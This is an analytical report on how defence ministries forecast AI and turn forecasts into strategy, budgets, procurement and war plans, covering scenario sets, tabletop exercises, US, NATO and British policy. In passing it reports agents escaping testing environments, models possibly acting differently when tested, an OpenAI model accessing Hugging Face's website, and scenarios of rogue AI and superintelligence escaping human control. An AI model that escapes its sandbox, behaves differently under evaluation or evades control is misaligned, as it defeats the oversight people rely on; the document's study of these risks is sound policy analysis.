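Events can show whether a set of scenarios covered a wide enough range, though it would be unfair to mark a single scenario right or wrong. The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2025) contains an earlier set, based on research from April to September 2023. At that time AutoGPT, an early AI agent, often got stuck in a loop. The experts the office consulted gave dates for the first AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never arrive.

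| 2023 scenario | What happens by 2030 | Events by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | AI still struggles with complex reasoning, and few organisations use agents | AI has already gone far beyond this |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Fairly narrow systems replace workers in some sectors | General models have led progress, with no large effect on total employment so far |
| AI "Wild West" | Many suppliers compete, including some in authoritarian states, and criminals misuse AI widely | Chinese models that anyone can download are months behind the best |
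| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers create autonomous agents in the late 2020s, and some agents hijack computers | Capable agents came sooner and mainly from large companies, and some escaped their testing environments |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company says it has built AGI, and testers can't tell whether it behaves differently during tests | Testers already have this problem |

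AI has advanced toward the more capable end of the scenarios' range, and faster than in any of them. Governments and companies have also cooperated less than in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, where they make some progress together on safety. In 2023 the office cited an estimate that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026, but this hasn't stopped progress.

The 2023 scenarios were most useful for thinking about testing. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, evaluators don't know whether their results reflect the system's real behaviour, because it may recognise that it is being tested. METR had to consider the same possibility when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A department that took the scenario seriously in 2023 would have had almost three years to work on better tests.

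The office moved the range upwards in its 2026 revision. The AI Disappoints scenario became Slow Burn, in which AI writes nearly all code, because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge into Take-Off, and lowered the safety score from 4 to 1. In 2023 it had deliberately left out mostly favourable futures, but it now added one, Augmented Growth, for balance.

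Anyone still using the old set of scenarios in 2026 would spend a fifth of their effort on a future that could no longer happen. At this pace, a ministry should expect to replace its AI scenarios every two or three years.

### Canadian, Dutch and European scenarios

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to produce 30 futures, from which they pick five. They preferred extreme futures, arguing that these are more challenging and that governments usually neglect them.

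Three of the five scenarios have superintelligence by 2030. People control it in two of these, but in the third it escapes control and eventually destroys or disempowers humanity. The scenario closest to current trends, Precarious Precipice, stops just short of AGI, but it may be the most useful to a defence ministry. In it, AI might suddenly enable one country to find and destroy another's mobile nuclear missiles, which would weaken deterrence. Armed forces that adopt AI too slowly fall behind, while those that adopt it too quickly become vulnerable to failures they don't understand.

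Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out futures where AI stays at roughly human level, because they expect superintelligence to follow AGI almost immediately. That forecast is disputed, and the omission removes the period a defence planner might most want to study. If AI stayed at that level for five years, armed forces would have to decide how many officers to replace and which decisions to leave to people, and none of the five scenarios would help them much with those choices.

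The Canadian report doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, though it calls a stall in progress unlikely and reliable human control of superintelligence by 2030 highly unrealistic. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to prepare. Their argument is convincing for cheap measures that help in most futures, such as protecting computer networks. It is less convincing for measures designed for single scenarios, which they also suggest acting on now, because some of these conflict. For example, they would remove regulatory barriers to AI adoption in case progress stalls, but limit overall adoption in case it doesn't.

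The Dutch set covers a much narrower range. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025), by Clingendael, an international relations institute in The Hague, presents three national security scenarios for the following three to five years. They concern the spread of open-source AI, the rise of agents, and a divided world in which Europe increasingly depends on others' technology. Clingendael's *Taking stock* explicitly excludes AGI from the study's scope and extrapolates from current trends in narrow AI.

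The stories contain military surprises even without AGI. In Clingendael's *Plausible Tomorrow 1*, hundreds of Chinese humanoid robots burn on a dock in Rotterdam after an attack that the police can't attribute to anyone. In the second scenario, the United Arab Emirates unveils a cheap AI-enhanced energy weapon that disables incoming missiles. Within weeks, China adapts it and secretly passes it to Russia, making Ukraine's attack drones and missiles obsolete. Clingendael adds that a European breakthrough could reverse the balance just as quickly. An air force could use this scenario to ask how many of its plans depend on drones getting through.

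The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* covers almost as wide a range as the Canadian set, from a plateau to an intelligence explosion. Its five scenarios vary two main factors: whether AI research becomes automated, and whether one developer or many lead the field. Each scenario has two endings. In the plateau scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, and the leading company bets on one enormous training run. If the run fails, investors leave and AI becomes an ordinary tool. If it succeeds, a competitor soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and NATO has to expand its cyber defence centre to operate around the clock.

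These scenarios are easier to check because they gave dates. The plateau scenario had progress stalling by late 2026, which did not happen, although AI could still plateau later. The prediction that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026 was correct.

| Scenarios | Slowest progress | Fastest progress | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2026 | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Outside the scope |
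| Canada | AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026 | Superintelligence, with or without human control | No probabilities, but some assumptions called unlikely |
| Netherlands | Current trends in narrow AI | Agents disrupt the economy and the military balance | Considers what could happen, not what will |
| Centre for Future Generations | AI reaches a plateau | AI research automates itself and causes an intelligence explosion | Calls the scenarios plausible |

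Clingendael's *Scenarios for the next three to five years* rejects probabilities most firmly, calling forecasting both impossible and harmful in such an uncertain field. Forecasters have made large errors about AI, but this position goes too far, because a ministry with a limited budget still has to decide whether to prepare first for a burning port or a rogue superintelligence. If it refuses to estimate which is more likely, it will probably choose the scenario its staff found more memorable.

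All four sets end around 2030, though the British analysts comment briefly on 2040. The UK Ministry of Defence's long-range survey, *Global Strategic Trends*, looks as far ahead as 2055 in its 2024 edition and treats AGI as a possibility on which experts disagree. That horizon suits a warship, which may serve for 30 years. But the survey covers the whole world's future, so it has little room to explain how AGI would affect a ship's crew or weapons, and a navy would have to write that scenario itself.

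### How tabletop exercises work

In a tabletop exercise, each player takes a role, such as defence secretary or head of a cyber command, and reads a briefing about an invented crisis. The players argue about what to do. The organisers then describe what happens next, sometimes adding information that contradicts the first briefing, and the players have to decide again. Afterwards they discuss which decisions were hard and why. An exercise can take a single afternoon and costs far less than moving real troops. This may be one reason the Harrigan amendment would have required the Pentagon to run such exercises.

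RAND developed its "Day After" format in the 1990s for nuclear crises and later used it for cyberattacks. Players deal with a crisis set some years in the future, then return to the present and discuss what the government should do now to prepare. In 2025 RAND published results from *Infinite Potential*, a series of AGI exercises in this format where players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers.

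One of RAND's scenarios, the Robot Insurgency, begins with deadly cyberattacks on the United States. Players did not know whether a foreign government, terrorists or AI agents acting without orders were responsible, and they found it very hard to choose a response without knowing. They might want to retaliate if China was behind the attacks, but they might need China's help to stop an AI that was out of control. If they wrongly blamed China, they could start a war with it when they most needed its help.

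The exercise also revealed a lack of preparation. The players needed specialists who could quickly analyse a rogue AI, plans for keeping essential services running, and reliable ways to talk to other governments, none of which can be created in the first hours of a crisis. Attribution has also been a problem in a real incident, when it took several days to identify the OpenAI model that accessed Hugging Face's website.

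Other exercises simulate the competition that leads up to AGI. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, mainly American and Chinese. They choose which technologies to research and which policies to adopt, and facilitators work out the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 games played over four years.

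Races between teams often made the situation less stable. Players regularly negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team that could steal a rival's model didn't need to match its research. Companies' interests often conflicted with those of their governments, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The point about security is probably the most practical for a defence ministry, which can help protect model developers against theft whether or not AGI is close.

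The main evidence that exercises can find real weaknesses comes from other fields. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about a new influenza virus that spread from China. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge, didn't have enough money, and struggled to get protective equipment to the states. Many of these problems, which the government had not fixed, appeared again when Covid-19 reached the United States a few months later.

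Crimson Contagion's organisers chose a pandemic as the starting point, so the exercise wasn't a forecast of Covid-19. The players' confusion would have been just as real if no new virus had appeared for 20 years. Likewise, if players in an AGI exercise can't agree on who may order a data centre to shut down, the government should settle the question, but their disagreement isn't evidence that anyone will need to give the order by 2030.

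### Do vivid stories distort judgement?

Psychologists have good evidence that detailed stories seem more likely than they are. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent and the first group's was 0.14 per cent, even though the second event includes the first and so can't be more likely.

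A similar shift can happen as people repeat a scenario's conclusions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, "including the possibility" of AGI or superintelligence within five years. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, later wrote that the exercise had concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. This summary omits the word "possibility", so a minister reading it could easily think that officials expect such systems by 2030.

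Defenders of scenarios reply that officials are just as likely to make the opposite mistake and ignore anything unfamiliar. Forecasters made this mistake in 2022 about the prospect of AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. A detailed story of how that might happen could have made them take the possibility more seriously. Scenario writers also usually present several contrasting futures so no single story dominates.

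Philip Tetlock's research suggests that contrasting stories aren't enough. When he asked political experts to work through detailed scenarios, they raised their estimates for so many of them that the probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent, and their forecasts became less accurate. A ministry can reduce this problem by getting the probabilities from a separate group who haven't read the stories. This is fairly easy with the British set because, although its five scenarios overlap, its three rates of progress are close to mutually exclusive. Forecasters can give each rate a probability and check that the total is 100 per cent.

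### Do designers decide what players find?

Exercises have a different weakness, which is that the people who write the rules can largely determine the result. In 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers then brought the ships back and restricted what he could do, and the American side won.

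A milder version of this criticism applies to Intelligence Rising. The game gives players rival teams and a path to very powerful AI, so it isn't surprising that they often race. If the designers had made AI progress slow and expensive, players might have spent more time on trade or climate policy. The 43 games also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they share a basic design and the paper relies on the experience of the people who ran them. The game therefore can't show that a real race is likely.

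RAND's organisers likewise decided that nobody would know who had launched the cyberattacks, so the exercise assumed that attribution would be difficult. The players did discover how much their response depended on identifying the attacker, a finding the organisers hadn't written into the briefing.

The better findings are those people can check outside the game. If players disagree about whether the defence secretary can take control of a private data centre, lawyers can look it up the next day. If nobody knows whom to call in Beijing about a rogue AI, the foreign ministry can find out whether such a contact exists. These gaps exist regardless of how the designers chose the crisis.

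Organisers can test findings about how people would behave by changing the assumptions and playing again. They could run the Robot Insurgency once with clear evidence against China, once with clear evidence of a rogue AI and once with neither. They could also run Intelligence Rising with slow progress, or invite players who doubt that AGI is coming. If the teams still raced or failed to write a lasting agreement, the designers' choices would be a much less convincing explanation for these results.

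## How forecasts reach strategy, budgets and operational plans

Suppose the Steering Committee concludes that AI agents will probably be able to do most of a division's supply planning by 2030. Before a division commander benefits, officials have to put that forecast into a strategy, find money, buy a system, train people to use it and rewrite plans that assume a large human staff. Each step has its own schedule, and most are slow compared with AI progress.

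### The budget cycle

The Pentagon decides what to fund through a yearly process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE), which dates from 1961. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes its four phases. In planning, the under secretary for policy turns the president's national security strategy and the Pentagon's national defence strategy into Defense Planning Guidance, which sets the services' priorities for investments and cuts. In programming, each service writes a five-year programme of forces, people and money, which the department's cost assessment office reviews. In budgeting, officials turn the programme's first year into a budget request, which usually goes to Congress in February. In execution, they compare spending with results.

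The Pentagon typically starts planning a budget more than two years before it can spend the money. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, so planners would have started work on it before October 2024, when the best models had task horizons of less than two hours. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Officials can revise the budget during the process, but late changes usually mean taking money from a programme that somebody wants to protect.

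The same calendar limits what the Steering Committee can achieve. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, weeks or days before the fiscal 2028 request would normally go to Congress. The committee could influence the fiscal 2029 programmes, which the services will still be writing, but that money will not be available until October 2028. In the 20 months between the report and the money, task horizons would grow sevenfold if they keep doubling every seven months, or 32-fold if they double every four.

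The committee has an important advantage because the deputy secretary of defense co-chairs it and manages the whole budget process. But the under secretary for policy, who leads the planning phase, and the director of the cost assessment office have no guaranteed seats on it. If the deputy secretary doesn't bring them in, a good forecast could reach Congress without reaching the people who write and check the five-year programme.

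The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), a panel set up by Congress, found that planning guidance often arrived too late, reflected compromise and sometimes gave the services nothing definite to act on. It also found that the offices that analyse the choices lacked staff, tools and time. When Congress fails to pass a budget by October, it usually passes a temporary measure that continues existing funding but forbids new programmes. A service with an approved plan for an AI system could therefore have to wait months to start it.

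The commission recommended replacing PPBE with a simpler system. The Department of Defense's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform and Other Budget Execution Flexibilities* (July 2025) set out changes to make money easier to move, citing the speed of technological change. But *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexibility they have already given it.

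### Procurement, doctrine and war plans

Once the money is available, buying a major weapon takes much longer than budgeting for it. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A faster route, for rapid prototyping and fielding, is supposed to take five years, but some programmes entered it with technology that was not ready.

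The department has tried to shorten delivery times. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the joint process for approving requirements, which could take two years before a programme began. That November he announced changes to how the Pentagon plans for and buys weapons, which *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed* (Blank, 2025) called the biggest in 60 years. It is too early to tell whether the average will fall, because most programmes now under way began under the old rules.

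Doctrine and war plans depend more on people than on factories. A joint doctrine publication commonly takes one to two years to write and approve, and officers then have to learn and practise it. Combatant commands, which control US forces in a region or for a particular kind of mission, write the plans for possible wars. A full plan can take a year or more to prepare, and staffs then revise it periodically.

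The stages need forecasts for very different periods.

| Stage | Usual pace | Period the forecast has to cover | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National defence strategy | Every four years | Five to ten years or more | Which threats and missions come first |
| Planning guidance and five-year programme | Yearly, starting over two years before spending | Two to seven years ahead | How much to spend on each force |
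| Major weapons | Over 12 years on average | Until the weapon leaves service | Crew size, spare computing power, room for upgrades |
| Commercial AI models | Weeks or months | The next few releases | Which models to test and approve |
| Doctrine and training | One to two years to write, longer to teach | Two to ten years | Which skills people must keep |
| War plans | A year or more to write, with periodic revisions | Up to about two years | What each side's AI can do in a war that starts soon |

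A single date for AGI doesn't serve any of these stages very well. Someone designing a destroyer needs a view of the 2040s, which no current method can provide with much accuracy, but can allow for that uncertainty by leaving room for new computers. A war planner mostly needs to know about systems that already exist or will soon, but has to update the plan far more often.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

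Official documents state some forecasts, but others are implied by decisions that make sense only if AI develops in a certain way. A reader can identify an implied forecast by asking what would have to be true about AI for the decision to be a good one. Implied forecasts are usually harder to check than stated ones because nobody has agreed on their wording.

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy as a six-page memo from Hegseth. The memo's only forecast with a timeframe is that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade." Hegseth gave no probability for this, set no test for what would count as redefining it, and did not mention AGI.

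The implied forecasts are much more specific. Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. This makes sense only if each new model is so much better than the last that a delay of a few months would hurt. He also told programme managers to buy systems with replaceable parts, which implies that today's components will soon be out of date. Both assumptions fit the measured trends.

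But Hegseth looked less far ahead when he described how the department should reorganise its work, asking staffs to imagine how they would have designed their procedures "if current AI technology existed when they were created." A headquarters that spends two years redesigning itself around the agents of January 2026 will finish with a structure suited to two-year-old agents. It might do better to design for a range of abilities and decide in advance which jobs would change if agents reached the upper end of that range.

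The most disputed line concerns alignment, which is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Hegseth wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that the department has to accept this. That judgement depends on at least two forecasts, one of how quickly rivals will gain from AI and one of how much damage a misaligned system could do.

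A simple calculation shows when the judgement would stop being right. Suppose a month of extra testing costs the armed forces D in lost advantage, a serious failure would cost L, and the testing reduces the chance of that failure by r. The testing is worthwhile if:

r × L > D

If a failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as a month's delay, a month of testing is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of failure by more than 0.1 percentage points. For a model that drafts routine emails, a failure would do little harm and Hegseth's ranking is probably correct. For an agent that can change orders across a command's network for days without supervision, the harm could be enormous. As agents become more capable, delay also does more harm, because a rival could use them too, so a forecast of faster progress doesn't settle whether to favour speed or caution. The memo applies one ranking to every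 system and sets no date for reconsidering it.

Hegseth also created more direct routes into operations. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name someone responsible for developing AI and ways of fighting in tandem. The cost assessment office would review the funding of exercises that didn't make meaningful use of AI. One of seven priority projects is to develop agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. These orders could change a war plan within months, long before new budget money arrives.

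### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in defence and intelligence. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), shifted the emphasis from cautious governance to fast adoption. Trump wrote that AI will be among the most transformative national security technologies in American history, a forecast so broad that nobody could score it for decades.

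In a memorandum, Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their procurement so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. He wanted to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. The memorandum also bars suppliers from being able to disable a system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without government approval. That clause implies that units will rely on commercial models so heavily that losing one could endanger a mission.

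Its most useful feature for forecasting is the schedule it sets. Hegseth had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and must then review it every year because AI is changing so fast. Agencies must also review their other AI guidance yearly. Over 12 months the task horizon grows about threefold on the slower trend and eightfold on the faster one, so a yearly review is a reasonable minimum. At each review, the reviewers could write down which abilities they expect AI to have by the next one, then start the next review by checking those predictions.

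The current directive, issued in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Basumallik and colleagues explain that a commander may meet this requirement by assessing the situation and sending out a weapon that then operates by itself, without a person controlling every shot. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

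The update was due by 3 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described continuing disagreement in July about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version since. Congress has considered a longer deadline and more detailed rules. Basumallik and colleagues report that the House draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill allowed a year for the update and required procedures for identifying who is responsible for starting, supervising and stopping an attack. The Senate draft would have written much more of the policy into law. A detailed law could stop the Pentagon from quietly lowering its standards, but lawmakers would have to amend it if its definitions went out of date.

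### Forecasts hidden in the budget

For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. For fiscal 2027 it requested more than $50 billion for one organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had about $225 million the year before. Congress decides how much of the requested money to provide. These figures aren't totals for AI spending, because much of a drone's cost is its airframe and engine, some drones need little AI, and an AI tool for accountants may be budgeted as ordinary software.

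The requests imply that uncrewed systems will do far more of the fighting within a few years. They are very weak evidence about AGI, because a cheap drone that recognises tanks would be worth buying even if general intelligence never arrived. The increase of more than 200-fold in a single year also shows that leaders can overcome the slow budget cycle when they want something enough. If the Steering Committee's members found its forecast convincing, they might not have to wait until fiscal 2029 to act on it.

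Hegseth made another large bet on 30 September, when he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). By 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The decision implies that autonomous warfare will be distinct enough to need its own headquarters. If every unit instead comes to use AI in everything it does, a separate command could compete with the commands that most need the technology.

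Personnel plans contain a less explicit forecast of AI progress. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a paper on the size and make-up of the armed forces, notes that Pentagon strategy documents describe AI as supporting personnel, not replacing them. This may be a policy commitment, but a service that bases its 2035 recruitment on it is also forecasting that AI will not make many of those jobs unnecessary.

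| Document or decision | Stated forecast | Implied forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 memo | AI will redefine military affairs within a decade | Models become outdated within months, and delay costs more than misalignment |
| Memorandum 11 | AI will be among the most transformative security technologies in US history | Abilities change enough each year to require new policy |
| Budget requests for autonomy | None | Uncrewed systems will soon do much more of the fighting |
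| Personnel plans | None | AI will mostly help people do their jobs |

The personnel forecast is hard to reconcile with the others. Officials could find such conflicts early if each document listed its assumptions about what AI will be able to do and in which year.

### Section 1533 and the speed of new models

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets a timetable for assessing military AI that differs from the technology's own. It requires a team under the chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team must finish it by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

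The first assessments could come two years after the act became law. Trends in task horizon imply growth of between 11-fold and 64-fold over that period. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, and Hegseth wants each one in use within 30 days of release. If the department meets that target, then by the time anyone has a framework for assessing models, it will have replaced nearly all the ones it was using when the law passed.

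Congress had reasons for allowing so much time. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the task is difficult and that lawmakers sometimes set unrealistic deadlines. Agreeing on a framework that covers both a maintenance tool and a targeting system could take a year. The team must also produce guidelines for future models, so its work could remain useful after individual models are retired. But the law doesn't require the Pentagon to repeat an assessment when a supplier replaces the model inside a system that has already passed.

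The law's definition of a major system leaves another gap because it covers only deployed systems with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people. The definition would exclude an agent that helped 40 officers write a war plan, even if a mistake could affect a whole theatre, but might include a popular travel-booking tool if a security breach in it would do serious harm.

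The team could avoid much of the delay by separating the tests every model needs from those that depend on how the model will be used. The framework must include procedures for accepting other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon could start with CAISI's results on a new model's general abilities. A command would then test only its own tasks, such as planning fuel deliveries from incomplete reports. An assessment could expire after a set period or a major update, and the tests could run automatically whenever a supplier offered a new version. Memorandum 11 ordered standard testing methods by 3 October 2026, eight months before the Section 1533 framework is due. However, Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear whether officials will coordinate the memorandum's procurement review with the team's work.

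### Too few people to check the systems

Faster testing requires people to design the tests and act on the results. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* covered the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, GAO found that the office overseeing the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

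The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each of the three staff, and even ten people would have had about 38 each. The services and agencies do much of the work, so the central office doesn't have to check every system itself. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, notes that nine of the ten components GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. GAO warned that this small survey can't represent the whole department.

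A Pentagon council meant to share solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said working together would have helped solve problems they had during that time. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage.

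In May 2025, Hegseth also ordered the office that tests weapons in realistic conditions cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, though staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He said the changes would make the forces more efficient, but they leave fewer people to test whether an AI system that works in a demonstration still works when an enemy is jamming it.

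These shortages affect forecasts as well as safety. If the Pentagon doesn't measure how well its current systems perform, it has no data of its own for projecting a trend and has to rely on tests of office work and software engineering.

### What commanders need from a forecast

A combatant commander needs to know which tasks AI will be able to do, by when and how reliably, and how people will be able to take over from it. A forecast such as "50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050" is of little use for this.

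The tasks should come from the command's own work. A staff might list the 50 jobs that limit how quickly the command can act, such as matching intelligence reports to targets, finding alternative ports or working out how much fuel a division needs. For each job, a forecaster could estimate when an AI agent will do it as well as a trained officer. The command would want a separate estimate for the enemy, whose staff may have different tools and accept more errors.

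A forecast's date has to match the decision it informs. If a command rewrites its main war plan in 2028, a forecast for 2035 is of little use to its planners, but one for the end of 2028 could change how quickly they expect an enemy to move. A training school might need a forecast for 2032 because its students will be running staffs by then.

For reliability, Memorandum 11 offers a sensible starting point. Trump defined it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and defined robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including unexpected ones. A commander needs estimates of both. Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If an agent has to complete n steps, gets each one right with probability q and can't correct its mistakes, the chance that it finishes without an error is:

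P = qⁿ

An AI agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of producing a 20-step supply plan with no errors. That chance rises to 82 per cent with 99 per cent reliability on each step, and to 98 per cent with 99.9 per cent reliability. Agents that check their own work can do better than this calculation implies, but an agent that has misunderstood the order may repeat the same mistake at every step.

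The last need is a way to override the system. Memorandum 11 defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it, so an off switch is not enough. Suppose an agent issues 600 supply orders an hour and an officer needs 30 seconds to check one. The command would need five officers to check every order, or a rule for choosing which ones to check. If the agent became ten times faster, checking every order would take 50 officers. A forecast of the agent's speed therefore affects how many supervisors the services have to train, even if the agent becomes no more intelligent.

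People also need enough time and skill to take over after they stop an agent. A command that has sent its human planners home can turn off a faulty system but may have nobody who can finish the plan.

A useful forecast might read, "There is a 70 per cent chance that by 1 October 2028 an agent will produce division fuel plans that experienced officers accept without major changes in 95 of 100 tests, with half the usual reports missing. In every test, an officer will be able to stop the agent within one minute and continue from its last approved step." The officers whom Hegseth told each command to appoint could update a few dozen forecasts like this every quarter. Harrigan's proposal would require the results to be added to contingency plans, but the January memo doesn't, so the commander would have to insist on it.

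### NATO's four-year cycle

NATO has to turn one view of the future into plans for 32 countries, which it does through a four-year defence planning cycle. Members first agree political guidance on what the alliance should be able to do. NATO's military commands calculate the forces this would require, and the alliance divides them into targets for each country. It then helps countries meet the targets and reviews their progress. Planners define the short term as up to six years, the medium term as about seven to 19 years and the long term as anything beyond that.

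Defence ministers agreed the most recent political guidance in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, and approved the resulting targets in June 2025. The main calculation therefore started from guidance written before most ministries had thought seriously about frontier models. Military planners could add newer information as they worked, but the next full chance to change the guidance is in 2027.

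It is also hard to set national targets for AI. NATO can ask a country for a brigade or an air defence battery and then check whether it exists. "AI-enabled command" is harder to check, because two countries can both claim to have it while one has a far better system. A more practical target would specify a result, such as producing an approved air tasking order within two hours. That target would still make sense if the underlying model changed every month.

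The slow cycle lets countries trust that an ally won't drop a commitment after one disappointing product launch, and it gives tank factories the several years of predictable orders they need. NATO can move much faster outside the cycle. In 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System, an AI-supported command tool made by the American company Palantir, about six months after setting out what it needed. That June its leaders agreed a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months.

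### Britain's Strategic Defence Review

Three outside reviewers led Britain's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, and the government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. They wanted the Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors and weapons across the services, to be in use by 2027. They also proposed that the Army draw about 20 per cent of its fighting power from crewed platforms, 40 per cent from reusable uncrewed systems and 40 per cent from single-use munitions and drones.

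This mix implies a strong forecast about autonomy, namely that uncrewed systems will be cheap and reliable enough to provide much of the Army's strength, even against jamming. Britain would have too few crewed vehicles if these systems prove unreliable, and may still be buying too many if they improve faster than expected. The review would have been easier to update if it had listed the performance and cost at which the 20-40-40 split should change.

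The reviewers recommended that the Ministry of Defence aim to sign contracts within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades to their parts and three months for commercial technology that it can use quickly. These separate deadlines suit an uncertain forecast because the ministry can choose a ship's hull now and its AI model much later. The reviewers also recommended spending at least 10 per cent of the equipment budget on novel technologies.

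The government promised a Defence Investment Plan for autumn 2025 to set out how it would fund the review's recommendations, but missed that date. In the meantime, a project manager could know that the government wanted more autonomous systems, but not how much money there would be for them or which older equipment the services would have to give up.

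## Planning when the forecasts disagree

Forecasters' dates for AGI range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond, and a navy ordering ships can't wait for them to agree. It can choose a plan that does reasonably well across many dates, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them. Planners usually build around the most likely date instead. If a navy does this for 2045 and AGI arrives in 2030, it may spend 15 years buying ships whose planned crews and computers no longer suit them.

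### Robust decision making

In 2003 Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, described a way to find such plans, now called robust decision making. It reverses the usual order of analysis, in which analysts agree on a best estimate of the future and then recommend the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that this order leads either to gridlock, because people argue about the estimate instead of the plan, or to overconfidence. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

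1. Officials and analysts agree on the goals, the available choices and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, recording how well the plan does each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes.
4. Officials weigh the cost of fixing each weakness, then test the revised plan in the same way.

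RAND tried this on the 25-year plan of a water agency in Southern California, which had not considered climate change. In 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than expected. Those failures came mainly from a combination of less rain, less of it reaching the aquifers, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water. The agency could use this result without predicting the climate. When RAND added a check every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand passed a preset limit, the number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and water storage early, which failed in 25 futures.

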